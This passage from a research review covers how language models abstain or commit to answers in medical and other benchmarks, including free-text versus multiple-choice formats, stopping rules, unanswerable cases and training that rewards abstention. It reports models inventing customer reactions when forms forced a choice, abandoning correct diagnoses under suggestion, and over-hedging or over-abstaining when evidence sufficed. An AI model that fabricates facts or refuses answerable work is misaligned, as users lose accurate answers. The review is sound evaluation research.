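- in a form with required fields, including a fixed list of sentiments, and no way to decline

The third format, a form with required fields, resembles a multiple-choice question with the right option deleted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers, in none of the forms that let it decline, and in all 40 of the forms with required fields. In a second test, about a support call that nobody had transcribed, it picked a customer sentiment from the required list in all 20 trials. The same forms had a free-text field for a quotation from the customer, and there it never invented one and wrote that no quote was available.

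Not every model behaved like this. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented reactions in 55% of its prose answers but in none of the forms with required fields, because it refused to fill them in. The nine small open-weight models invented reactions in at least 65% of their prose answers, so their rates had little room to rise. Across all 13 models, the rate averaged 75% in prose, 77% with the form that allowed declining and 85% with required fields.

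Usman generated the posts from templates, then graded the prose with a judge model and the forms with code, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100% is far too large to come from the templates or the grading. For that model, a forced choice greatly overstates how often it would make something up in conversation.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, made a much smaller comparison in medicine. They wrote six real patient cases, mostly with scans or X-rays, in both formats and gave them to seven systems. In 16 of the 42 pairs, the system passed in only one format, ten times in free text and six times in multiple choice. But six of the ten free-text passes came from a single case about the neck. The grading was also stricter in multiple choice, where a system failed if it picked the right option for the wrong reasons. And some of the 16 differences may have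 nothing to do with format, since a system can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

### Accuracy without the options

Most studies that remove the options measure accuracy, which falls sharply. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, built FreeMedQA, which pairs multiple-choice medical questions with free-response versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39 points lower on the free-response versions. Humans scored 22 points lower, so much of the models' drop is probably because recalling an answer is harder than recognising one.

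Newer models still show a large drop. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,576 medical questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and even the least affected model lost about 24 points. The size of the drop also depends on the questions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B lost about 17 points on MedQA but 54 on a public set of dermatology cases.

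None of these drops in accuracy shows that a model failed to abstain. Suppose a model gets 82 of 100 answerable questions right with options and 51 right without them. Its accuracy without options is 51% whether it answered the other 49 wrongly or wrote "I don't know" each time.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's news with and without multiple-choice options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them, and the chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. The judges had to mark replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect, so admitting that a search had failed earned the same score as making up a figure.

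Singh and colleagues also hid the whole question. GPT-4o still picked the right option 37% of the time, while free-response accuracy was close to zero for all three models. A model that can't see the question should abstain, but free-response accuracy would be near zero whether the models always abstained or always guessed.

### MedRoundsQA and the resident physicians

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,387 diagnostic cases from exam collections and a medical journal, first without the answer options and then in conversation. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points. For the conversations, the researchers turned each case into a structured record and gave it to a simulated patient. The tested model saw only a short note with examination findings and had up to 20 turns to ask about the rest. The 15 models scored a further 13 to 39 points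 lower in conversation than when they read the full record. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and Kimi-K2.5, the best model in the conversations, fell from 72% to 42%. For most models, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They got 48% right on average, against 27% for five models, and every physician scored higher than every model. This is evidence that the simulated patient reveals enough for a skilled questioner to solve many of the cases. It is weaker evidence about current models, since the five included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Kimi-K2.5. The physicians also took about 7 turns on average, compared with 12 for the models, so a short conversation doesn't prove that the questioner settled on an answer too early.

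Mohamed and colleagues then examined 943 wrong consultations by three of the models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that would have settled the case, which can lead it to commit to a diagnosis too early. But in 40%, the model hedged or suggested further tests when the reviewers thought it already had enough evidence for a diagnosis, which is the opposite of failing to abstain. The test counts both as wrong answers. Its last instruction is to give a single provisional diagnosis, so it leaves no room to abstain at the end, even when abstaining is warranted.

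### A clean test

The evidence so far doesn't show that multiple choice generally understates failures to abstain. Multiple choice does overstate how many questions a model can answer unaided. Whether it makes a model look better or worse at abstaining seems to depend on the model, what is missing from the question, and whether the model is allowed to decline. Settling this would take a test that presents the same cases with and without options, keeping the information and grading the same.

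The altered MedQA questions can't test this. They lack only the right option, so hiding the whole list leaves an ordinary question that the model should answer. Instead, each case needs a complete version and a version without the facts that decide the answer, and the model should see each version with and without the options. The question also has to make sense without its options. Without the four drugs listed, several antidepressants would be defensible answers to the question about the sleepless woman, so it would be better to ask for her diagnosis.

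The permission to abstain should be identical in every test format and should appear in the instructions. The answer-pooling experiment by Eltahir and colleagues and the CLEAR study showed that including an option to abstain among the answer choices, or rewording that option, changes how often models abstain.

To keep the grading the same, the model should reply in its own words even when it can see the options, and the judge should not know which version the model saw. Another version could show the options and require a letter. Comparing free-text replies with and without the options would show the effect of seeing them. Comparing the letter answers with free-text replies to the same options would show the effect of having to choose one. Usman's results suggest that having to choose could strongly affect some models.

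The comparison needs the complete cases as controls because some models abstain often even when the right answer is in the list, as *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* showed. Suppose that hiding the options lowers a model's false-answer rate from 60% to 50% but raises its false-abstention rate from 5% to 15%. The model has become more cautious overall, but no better at telling which cases it can answer.

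Each model should also answer every version several times, to separate the effect of the format from variation between attempts. With 250 incomplete cases in each format, a difference of about nine percentage points in one model's false-answer rate would be hard to attribute to chance. Comparing how the models rank in each format would require many more than five models.

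## Turning an exam question into an open-ended conversation

Most multi-turn medical tests start from exam questions or published case reports, because these come with a full patient record and an agreed answer. Turning one into an open-ended conversation takes seven steps:

1. Split the record into single facts.
2. Choose what the model sees at the start.
3. Give the rest to the respondent, and limit how much one reply can reveal.
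4. Let the model ask or answer at every turn, under some stopping rule.
5. Set a turn cap, and decide what happens when a model reaches it.
6. Remove the answer options, and drop or rewrite any question that depends on them.
7. Fix the reference answer.

Li and colleagues developed most of this procedure for MediQ. They applied it to MedQA and to 140 skin cases from the CRAFT-MD collection, but kept the multiple-choice options. Dang and colleagues prepared KnowGuard's 3,061 cases in the same way, but removed the options and added AfriMed-QA as a third source.

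### Splitting the record

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 break each record into "atomic facts", the smallest statements that still make sense alone. The record of the sleepless woman yields ten, including that she takes no medication and that she wakes early and can't get back to sleep.

Information can disappear at this step without anyone noticing. According to the woman's record, she lost weight because of her poor appetite. The list of facts includes the weight loss but not its cause. This does little harm here, since the opening mentions her appetite, but unexplained weight loss in a tired patient would normally make a doctor look for other diseases.

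Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, took two precautions when they built MINT, a benchmark of 1,035 cases. They told the model that split each case to copy each piece word for word before rephrasing it, and to cover the whole text, which makes omissions easy to find. They also joined the rephrased pieces back together and compared models' accuracy on the result with their accuracy on the original case. The average difference was less than one percentage point. The medical model Med42-8B lost almost ten points on one source, but that source has only 62 cases, so the loss is about six answers. This comparison needs no respondent or conversation, and it would work equally well for MediQ's atomic facts.

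### What the model sees first

MediQ's opening facts, which KnowGuard also uses, already include the sleepless woman's age, her sex and three symptoms that have lasted six weeks.

Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) object in *MeDxAgent* that such an opening gives away part of the case. In their own benchmark, MeDxBench, which has 4,421 cases from five public sources, the model starts with no information about the patient. It asks what brings the patient in, the simulated patient names a main concern, and the model has to ask for everything else, including age and sex. When the researchers required GPT-4o to ask for age and sex first, its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.8%. Part of the added difficulty therefore lies in whether the model asks for basic details that a clinic's booking form would already have collected.

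The wording of the question can reveal more than the opening facts do. Another MediQ case opens with a 27-year-old woman who is nine weeks pregnant and has come for a prenatal visit. The question is what most likely caused her anaemia, but the opening doesn't mention that she has anaemia, so the model learns the most important finding before it has asked anything. Anyone converting a case should count the question as part of the opening.

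Another problem is that case reports often name the diagnosis in the text. Sanghvi and colleagues deleted these mentions and checked by hand that they had not removed any clinical evidence.

### Replies, turns and the cap

The respondent receives the remaining facts. In MediQ, it selects at most two that answer the model's question, or replies that the patient cannot answer if none does. A separate check is needed to confirm that a simulated patient follows these rules. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) also describes a limit of two facts per reply, but divides the record between a patient and a "reporter". This division makes sense because patients can describe how they have been sleeping but rarely know their sodium level.

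The limit on facts per reply sets the minimum number of turns needed to collect every fact. The woman's ten facts take at least five turns to collect at two per reply, and at least ten at one per reply. If the test allows fewer turns, the model can't collect them all, however good its questions are.

Researchers also need to agree on what one turn is. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) counts one message from the model plus one reply as a turn and leaves out the patient's opening statement, so a message containing four questions still counts as one turn. MediQ avoids this by telling the model to ask one specific question at a time.

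Sanghvi and colleagues cap conversations at 20 turns, a figure they take from MediQ. If a conversation reaches the cap, they score the diagnosis the model is most confident in. This keeps the scoring simple, but it counts the model as having answered even if it still rates the evidence as inadequate. A test of abstention should at least record which answers it forced.

### The formal version

The record is a set of facts *K* = {*k*₀, *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ}, where *k*₀ is the opening. If *r*ₜ stands for the facts in the reply to question *t*, then what the model knows grows as

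*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ ∪ *r*ₜ, starting from *K*₀ = {*k*₀}

and the stopping rule maps *K*ₜ to "ask" or "answer".

Li and colleagues also define the subset of facts, *S*, that the model needs to answer. They describe the goal as reaching *K*ₜ = *S*, but a model that also has irrelevant facts is no worse off, so the condition that matters is *S* ⊆ *K*ₜ. A model that answers before meeting this condition commits prematurely, and one that keeps asking questions afterwards wastes turns.

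When the record has no answer to a question, *r*ₜ is empty and *K*ₜ stays the same. The formula doesn't account for the failed question, which remains in the model's input and seems to distract it. When Li and colleagues deleted such exchanges before GPT-3.5 gave its answer, accuracy rose by two points.

### Stopping rules

Li and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to stop, and most later medical tests use one of them or something similar.

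| Rule | What the model writes at each turn | When it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Either a question or an answer | When it writes an answer |
| Yes/no | Whether it is confident enough to answer | When it writes "yes" |
| Numerical | A confidence score | When the score passes a threshold |
| Five-point scale | A rating from "very unconfident" to "very confident", each defined in words | When the rating passes a threshold |
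| Fixed length | Only questions | After a set number of questions |

The same name can cover different rules. The numerical score runs from 0 to 1 in MediQ and from 1 to 5 in KnowGuard.

Researchers often ask the model to give a reason with its decision, use repeated sampling, or do both. In repeated sampling, they run the same prompt several times and take the average score or the majority decision. GPT-3.5 did best on MediQ with the five-point scale, written reasoning and three samples. Its accuracy was about 22% higher, in relative terms, than with the implicit rule. Repeated sampling without reasoning made accuracy worse.

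A written reason does not guarantee a sound decision. In a sample output that Li and colleagues print for the sleepless woman, the model decides that it is confident enough to choose a treatment because her symptoms suggest depression, which calls for drugs "like paroxetine or trazodone". Those are two of the four options, so the model has not yet settled on one answer.

Dang and colleagues used these rules as baselines for their own, which uses information from outside the model. They built a network of medical facts from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. After each reply, their system retrieves facts related to what the patient has said, ranks them and gives the highest-ranked ones to GPT-4, which then decides whether to ask another question or answer. The method is meant to base that decision on what evidence is missing instead of how confident the model is.

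Some rules need rewriting when the answer options are removed. On MediQ's five-point scale, "very confident" means that the evidence is strong enough to eliminate the other answers, and "very unconfident" means that a choice would be close to random guessing. Neither definition works without a list of options, so an open-ended version could instead ask whether the evidence rules out the other likely diagnoses.

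The list of options may also affect how soon models stop asking questions. In MediQ, where the list was visible, the models asked no questions in most cases under the implicit rule. In KnowGuard, where it was hidden, GPT-4 averaged more than eight turns under the implicit rule. The two studies differ in other ways, perhaps including the exact prompt and version of GPT-4, so this is only a hint that a visible list encourages early answers.

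A rule with a threshold also changes what the test measures, because the result depends on the researcher's choice of threshold as well as on the model. Li and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the best result for each rule, which shows what a model can do with a well-chosen threshold, not how it would behave without one. The implicit and yes/no rules have no threshold, so the model itself decides when to answer.

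Sanghvi and colleagues have the model list three possible diagnoses after each turn and stop the conversation when its confidence in one of them reaches 95%. When they removed this rule and let every conversation run for 20 turns, accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 51.7% under the rule. They conclude that the rule is well calibrated. The result shows that stopping early did not reduce accuracy, but conversations under the rule still lasted 16.3 turns on average, and the model may well have had enough information long before that.

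### The sleepless woman, turn by turn

The table shows one possible conversation with the 40-year-old woman. The first question and its reply come from Li and colleagues, and the later ones are illustrations based on facts from her record. The last column counts how many of the nine standard symptoms of major depression the model has been told about so far. A diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest.

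| Turn | The model asks about | What the reply adds | Symptoms known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | | Trouble falling asleep, poor appetite and tiredness for six weeks | 3 |
| 1 | Her bedtime | She goes to bed early but can't fall asleep | 3 |
| 2 | Depression in her family | Nothing, as the record doesn't cover it | 3 |
| 3 | Her mood | She is increasingly irritable and hopeless | 4 |
| 4 | Her work | Her concentration and interest have declined | 6 |
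| 5 | Illnesses and medicines | No significant past illness and no medication | 6 |

The question about bedtime uses a turn and adds almost nothing. A good doctor might well ask the question about her family, but it gets no answer because the exam's author had no reason to include one. A conversation converted from an exam question has the same gaps, so a model that asks sensible questions can look inefficient.

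The model has enough symptoms for a diagnosis after turn 4, but a careful doctor would also want to rule out a drug or another illness as the cause, which requires the information in turn 5. Two clinicians could therefore disagree about which facts belong in *S*, and about whether a model that answers after turn 4 has answered too early.

Li and colleagues' printed example includes only the first of these turns, followed by a sample final answer of option D, trazodone. At that point the model has received three symptoms and no information about the woman's mood, but the test still counts its answer as a success if trazodone is the exam's answer.

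The hint in the list of drugs helps explain how a model can narrow down the answer with so little information about the patient. In Li and colleagues' sample assessment, the model has seen only the opening facts and the list, but it sets aside diazepam and zolpidem because neither is a main treatment for depression. With no patient information, GPT-3.5 got 37% of the MedQA questions right from the question and the options, where chance is 25%. It got 46% with the opening facts and 56% with the full record.

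Newer tests still give the model a short list of possible answers. *ATPO* (2026) describes a similar test in which the model learns that an eight-month-old boy keeps getting infections, and then chooses between HIV and three inherited enzyme deficiencies. A doctor who heard the same opening would have to consider many more diagnoses.

### Why "best treatment" stops having one answer

Hiding the four drugs causes a different problem, because the question may then have more than one good answer. The exam asks only which of the four is best, and that can have one answer even when many other treatments exist. Once the model recognises depression, it can rule out the two sedatives and has only paroxetine and trazodone to compare.

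Without the list of answer options, the model could reasonably suggest sertraline, which is in the same class as paroxetine. It could also suggest talking therapy or mirtazapine, an antidepressant that also tends to improve sleep and appetite. Any of these might suit the woman as well as the exam's answer does. The choice would depend on what she has tried before, which side effects she minds most and what she can get where she lives, but her record doesn't include any of this information.

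Further questions can't settle the matter either, because the respondent has no more information to give. A model that names the diagnosis but declines to pick a single drug would fail the test, even though that is a sensible response, while one that guesses the drug in the answer key would get full marks.

Dang and colleagues kept the exam questions and, at the grading stage, had a judge match each free-text answer to the nearest original option. That lets them use more questions, but the judge then has to count an answer of "sertraline" as one of four drugs that the model was never shown.

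### Keeping only questions with one answer

The alternative is to filter the questions before the test. Chandak and colleagues kept a question only if someone could infer the correct answer, or a paraphrase of it, without seeing the options, and if no other answer would also be correct. Two people rated the questions, and both had to agree that a question passed. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Chandak and colleagues say that the filter removed more than half of the questions, and that science and maths questions were more likely to pass.

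Other teams give the job to a language model. The prompts they have published look for two kinds of fault.

A model can spot some faults from the form of a question, without much medical knowledge. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), GPT-5.2 sorted 4,958 medical questions into keep, drop and borderline. It was instructed to drop questions that ask for the one false statement, questions whose options refer to each other, and entries that merely label a body part.

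It is harder to judge whether a question has only one correct answer. The prompt in *Med-R³* (2025) requires that a medical question still have a single correct answer once the options are removed, and that this answer not be a range or a vague value. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) also rejects any question that requires comparing the options to find the best one, or that contains the words "which of the following". It would reject the question about the sleepless woman for both reasons.

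The ban on "which of the following" is too strict. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" works as an open question if it starts with "What" instead, and Fang and colleagues include this change as an example in their splitting prompt. The number of questions kept depends a great deal on such details. The filter in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions (59%), and it probably discarded some that would have worked as open questions.

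For a conversation about a patient, the filter has to apply to the full record. A question passes if a clinician who has read the full record, but not the answer options, would reach the reference answer and no other. It would be safest to have two clinicians write down their own answers before seeing the reference answer, because seeing it first may make it seem more obvious than it is.

The opening facts alone should not be enough for a model to reach the answer. If they are, the case doesn't test whether the model asks questions when it should and stops when it has enough information. Giving several models only the opening facts, without the answer options, would show which cases have this problem. It is better to flag these cases than to delete them, since a model may have reached the right answer by guessing a common disease.

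Many failed treatment questions can be fixed by asking for the diagnosis instead, which for the sleepless woman would be major depression. Sanghvi and colleagues kept only cases that ask for a diagnosis. Of their 4,421 cases, 546 still have more than one correct label, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. Chandak and colleagues also suggest listing several reference answers where a question needs them.

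A benchmark made up of diagnoses leaves out whole areas of medicine. It can't show whether a model would hold back when choosing a treatment, which is often when a doctor has the most reason to do so.

### Free questioning and scripted release

In the setup described so far, called free questioning, the model has to ask for every fact. This tests both whether it asks useful questions and whether it knows when to stop. A model that answers wrongly after three turns may have stopped too soon, or it may have asked three poor questions and concluded that a fourth would not help.

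In scripted release, the facts arrive in a fixed order whatever the model does. In MINT, which uses this method, Fang and colleagues split each case into an average of about nine pieces and show the model one per turn. In the main version, the model sees the question and options first, then replies at every turn with "wait", "answer" or "change", where "change" revises an earlier answer. The model waits instead of asking questions, so the test measures only its decisions about when to stop.

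Scripted release is much easier to reproduce than free questioning. It needs no respondent, and *K*ₜ is the same for every model at every turn, so two models that answer at different points have made different decisions on the same evidence. In free questioning, *K*ₜ depends on what each model has asked. It can also depend on chance, because Li and colleagues allowed some randomness in their respondent, so the same question could get different replies. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* describes a respondent with no randomness and no memory of earlier turns, which makes the reply to a given question repeatable, but two models will still ask different questions.

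A fixed script also allows experiments that free questioning doesn't. Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to turn 2, 5 or 10 of a ten-turn case, changing nothing else, and found that showing the results earlier led models to answer earlier. They also ran a version that withholds the question until the last turn, so the model can't answer too soon.

The main weakness of scripted release is that a model can see the whole case by always waiting for the last piece, without having to work out what is missing. With a real patient, the next fact usually comes only if somebody asks for it. In scripted release, the facts also follow the order the exam author chose, so a model that has seen many such questions may guess that the test results are still to come.

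Either design has to specify whether the first answer is final. In MediQ it ends the conversation. In MINT the model can change its answer, so Fang and colleagues report the accuracy of both the first answer and the last. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses gradual release outside medicine, with a simulated user who reveals an instruction piece by piece. The conversation ends only when the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to reveal, so the model can keep guessing after a wrong attempt. That suits a study of how well models recover from a bad start, but a test of abstention has to count an early wrong answer as an error.

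Tests with free questioning can also control for medical knowledge. *Hx2Dx* (2026) presents 1,000 cases derived from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in two ways, once with the whole case given in advance and once through questioning. The difference between the two scores measures how much worse a model does when it has to collect the facts itself, although both poor questions and poor decisions about when to stop contribute to that difference. *DiagTrace* (2026) takes the opposite approach to MINT and isolates the asking. It tells the model the diagnosis at the start and has it reconstruct how the case unfolded, with at most one new event per reply. The model can't commit to a wrong diagnosis, so the result depends largely on what it asks.

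## Including cases that no further question can settle

In most multi-turn medical tests, including MediQ and Dang and colleagues' KnowGuard, the respondent holds the complete record, so a model can solve every case by asking enough questions. These tests measure deferral but not final abstention, a difference *ROUNDS* also points out. They never penalise a system for always ending with an answer, because every case has an answer to find.

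Ending without an answer can only lower a model's score in a test like this. Mohamed and colleagues describe four failed consultations from MedRoundsQA, three of which end without a diagnosis. They are right to call these errors, since the evidence was available. But if developers choose models by their scores on such a test, they will favour models that always give a diagnosis, even when the evidence can't support one.

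A test that withholds information must also let the model decline to answer. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a simulated patient who knows only part of the case, such as 80% of the symptoms. Some of those cases may be impossible to settle, but the model must commit to a diagnosis after every round.

### How unanswerable cases change a ranking

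Suppose a test has 80 answerable cases and 20 unanswerable ones. System A answers every case and gets 64 of the answerable ones right. System B answers 70 of the answerable cases, gets 60 right, and abstains on 15 of the unanswerable ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong answers to answerable cases | 16 | 10 |
| Unwarranted abstentions | 0 | 10 |
| Answers to unanswerable cases (all wrong) | 20 | 5 |
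| Warranted abstentions | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy on answerable cases | 80% | 75% |
| False-answer rate | 100% | 25% |
| False-abstention rate | 0% | 12.5% |
| Score with +1 right, 0 abstention, −1 wrong | 28 | 45 |

A does better on accuracy, but B does better on the score in the last row. Adding the 20 cases would not have changed the ranking by itself, because A still leads by 64 to 60 if wrong answers lose no points and abstentions earn none.

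A large enough penalty for wrong answers puts B ahead even without the unanswerable cases. With a penalty of *w* points for each wrong answer, A scores 64 − 16*w* and B scores 60 − 10*w* on the 80 answerable cases, so B leads only when *w* is above 2/3. With the unanswerable cases included, the scores are 64 − 36*w* and 60 − 15*w*, and B leads when *w* is above 4/21, or about 0.19. Including these cases therefore makes the ranking depend much less on the exact penalty the researchers choose.

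Twenty unanswerable cases are too few for a precise estimate, though. If B abstains on 15 of 20, its true abstention rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. The combined score also depends on the share of unanswerable cases in the test, so researchers should report the two error rates with it.

### Building the cases

The most direct method is to delete the deciding fact from the respondent's record, but one deletion is often not enough. If the author deletes the sleepless woman's hopelessness, her record still contains five symptoms of depression, including loss of interest, which is enough for a diagnosis. The author would have to delete the loss of interest too.

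A patient who can't say whether she feels hopeless would be odd, since people usually know. It is more natural to delete something a patient might really not know, such as the result of a test that nobody ran. The right ending may then be a referral for that test.

The answerable cases need gaps too. If patients say "I don't know" only in unanswerable cases, a model can score well by abstaining as soon as those words appear. Deleting an unimportant fact from each answerable case would prevent this.

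A question can also be unanswerable because it has a false premise. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ask how many eggs tigers lay, and pair this with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger has. They matched the answerable and unanswerable questions on length and similarity of meaning, so that models couldn't easily tell them apart by their wording.

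Models seem to spot false premises more easily than missing facts. Without a search tool, the nine models that Xie and colleagues tested abstained on an average of 70% of the false-premise questions but only 28% of those with missing or ambiguous context, some of which came from MediQ. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about images. Abstention was lowest, at 26%, when the researchers hid the evidence in the image and left the question unchanged. Deleting a fact also leaves the question looking normal, so a test that uses mostly false premises would probably make models look more careful than one based on deletions.

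Another option is to have the user propose only wrong diagnoses. This makes a case unanswerable only if the model has to choose from the proposals. In free text, a model with enough evidence should reject them and give the right diagnosis. *ROUNDS* tested this by presenting each full case without options and then telling the model that experienced clinicians favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses, although no clinical finding had changed. It replaced 116 with wrong ones, usually the one suggested, and abstained on the other 43. Testing final abstention in free text would also require deleting the deciding fact.

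### Checking that a case is unanswerable

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, give a formal test of whether the known facts settle a question. They treat a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and rules that connect them. The question is settled if every combination of values that fits the rules and the known facts gives the same answer. In their own tests the model can always obtain the missing values, but the definition also works for cases where it can't. If *R* is everything the respondent can reveal, including the opening, then

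a case is unanswerable if at least two different answers are consistent with *R*

One of their examples shows why authors need to check each case separately. The model has to identify an animal that can swim, which may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can always do so by asking about gills, eggs and feathers. If the author deletes the fact about feathers, the penguin and turtle cases become unanswerable, because both animals lay eggs and neither has gills. The other two cases remain answerable, because only the shark has gills and only the dolphin has neither gills nor eggs.

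Medicine rarely has such complete rules, although a database of diseases and symptoms can stand in for them. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that stops asking questions when none of those remaining is expected to narrow down the diagnosis, when one diagnosis passes 95% probability, or after five questions. If several diagnoses remain, the system names a family of diseases that covers at least half of the original candidates, or abstains if no family does. People who write unanswerable cases need to allow for partial answers like these, because a doctor who can't tell which type of pneumonia a patient has may still be right to say "pneumonia".

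For most patient records, clinicians have to make this check. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) built Safe-Psych from 1,048 psychiatric notes from a hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists read each anonymised note and judged whether it supported a diagnosis, and a third settled any disagreements. The first two agreed on 90.4% of the notes, mainly because most notes were clearly sufficient. Both judged 9% of the notes insufficient and they disagreed on another 10%, so when at least one judged a note insufficient, the other agreed only about half the time. A stricter benchmark would keep only the notes on which the first two psychiatrists agreed.

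Models can also guess the original diagnosis after the deciding fact has been deleted. Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model gets roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases right from the opening information alone. A correct guess does not prove that the remaining facts support the answer, but an author who sees many correct guesses should recheck the deletion.

Huang and colleagues prevent lucky guesses by giving several cases the same visible facts but different hidden answers. The same idea works for unanswerable cases. For the sleepless woman, an author could write one full record in which she is hopeless and has lost interest in things, and another in which her mood is normal and a blood test reveals a physical illness. The respondent would receive only the facts the two records share. If clinicians find both records plausible, those facts cannot settle the case.

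### What models do when there is nothing left to ask

Safe-Psych reveals each note in three to five sections. After each one, the model can diagnose, ask for more information or decline. The prompt for the last section includes the sentence "No further patient information is available." If the model still asks for more, Presacan and colleagues count the request as abstention.

They also gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the whole note at once and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases in which the psychiatrists had judged the evidence insufficient. Some of these diagnoses may be defensible, given how often the psychiatrists disagreed about such cases. When the notes arrived in sections, prompting the models to be cautious reduced premature diagnoses but also led them to miss diagnoses they could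 have made.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let models choose between diagnosing, asking for another fact and handing the case to a clinician, a form of final abstention that they call "deferring". They used 50 synthetic cases and revealed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence. Given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

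Qwen's requests may have been reasonable, because the prompt never said that nothing was left to ask. Without an announcement like the one in Safe-Psych, a test can't distinguish a model that fails to recognise that a case can't be settled from one that reasonably expects more information. Yang and Wu's cases also have no labels for when handing over is right, so the results show that the models behave differently but not which one behaves best.

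### Holding an abstention under pressure

A model that correctly abstains at first may later switch to an answer the user suggests. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 17 models for this with a "stick-or-switch" test. They used two sets of medical exam questions, including MedQA, and a set of real clinical cases. The model first chooses between the target and a wrong diagnosis. Each later turn offers another wrong diagnosis, and the model either sticks with its choice or switches.

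In one version, the target is the right diagnosis. In the other, the researchers remove the right diagnosis and make "None of the Above" the target, so sticking with it means continuing to abstain. They measure how many cases survive to turn *T*:

*C*_T = (number of cases in which the model chose the target at every turn from 1 to *T*) / (number of cases)

Small error rates compound under this formula. If a model chooses the target 90% of the time at each turn, it chooses the target at all three turns in about 73% of cases (0.9³). The conversation ends at the first wrong choice, so the model can't get credit for switching back. The models also answered with some randomness, so each extra turn added another chance of a wrong choice.

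On the real clinical cases, presenting the options one at a time instead of all together lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points. Guo and colleagues report that correct abstention fell much more, by an average of 32 points. The drop was largest for the larger models, while the small ones already had trouble abstaining when the options were presented together.

On the same cases, GPT-5.2 lost only 2 points of accuracy but 30 points of correct abstention. GPT-4o lost 17 points of accuracy and 50 of correct abstention.

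The researchers then tested whether models that had chosen "None of the Above" would switch for good reasons, by offering them either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. Guo and colleagues describe several models as "blind switching", meaning they accept right and wrong suggestions at similar rates. Their examples include three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which accepted wrong suggestions about 47% of the time on the real clinical cases. GPT-4o could partly tell the difference, accepting 94% of right suggestions, but it still gave up correct abstentions too easily, accepting 53% of wrong ones.

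GPT-5.2 came closest to switching only when it should, accepting 93% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones. At that 20% rate, two wrong suggestions in a row would make a model abandon 36% of its correct abstentions (1 − 0.8² = 0.36).

This test has several turns but is still multiple choice. The model sees the patient's full description from the start, asks no questions, and learns no new facts about the patient. Choosing "None of the Above" therefore means that the listed diagnoses are wrong, not that the case cannot be settled.

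### Rewarding abstention in training

Once a test includes unanswerable cases, developers can train models on them too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, models did worse when a task arrived in pieces. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, tried to fix this with a training method, RLAAR. In most training conversations, the model receives every piece of a maths or programming problem and earns 1 point for solving it. In the rest, the researchers withhold the last pieces, and the model earns 1 point for abstaining.

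The table shows how the scores of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed as the researchers raised the share of unsolvable conversations. The solving score is accuracy when the task arrives in pieces, as a percentage of accuracy when the model sees it all at once. The abstention score is the percentage of unsolvable conversations in which the model abstains.

| Share of unsolvable conversations | Solving score | Abstention score |
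|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 0.4 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Including a small share of unsolvable conversations improved both scores. The researchers' explanation is that a model that earns points only for solving keeps guessing early, and its wrong guesses then mislead it later in the conversation. Beyond a share of 0.2, abstention kept improving, but solving got increasingly worse. At 0.5 the model would look best on abstention alone, since it abstained on 92.8% of the unsolvable problems, but it had lost most of its ability to solve the others when they were given in pieces.

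RLAAR may teach deferral more than final abstention. An unsolvable conversation in its training stops early, and at that point the model cannot distinguish it from a solvable conversation that is still in progress, so it can learn that it doesn't have enough information yet but not that the information will never come.

### How earlier turns affect abstention

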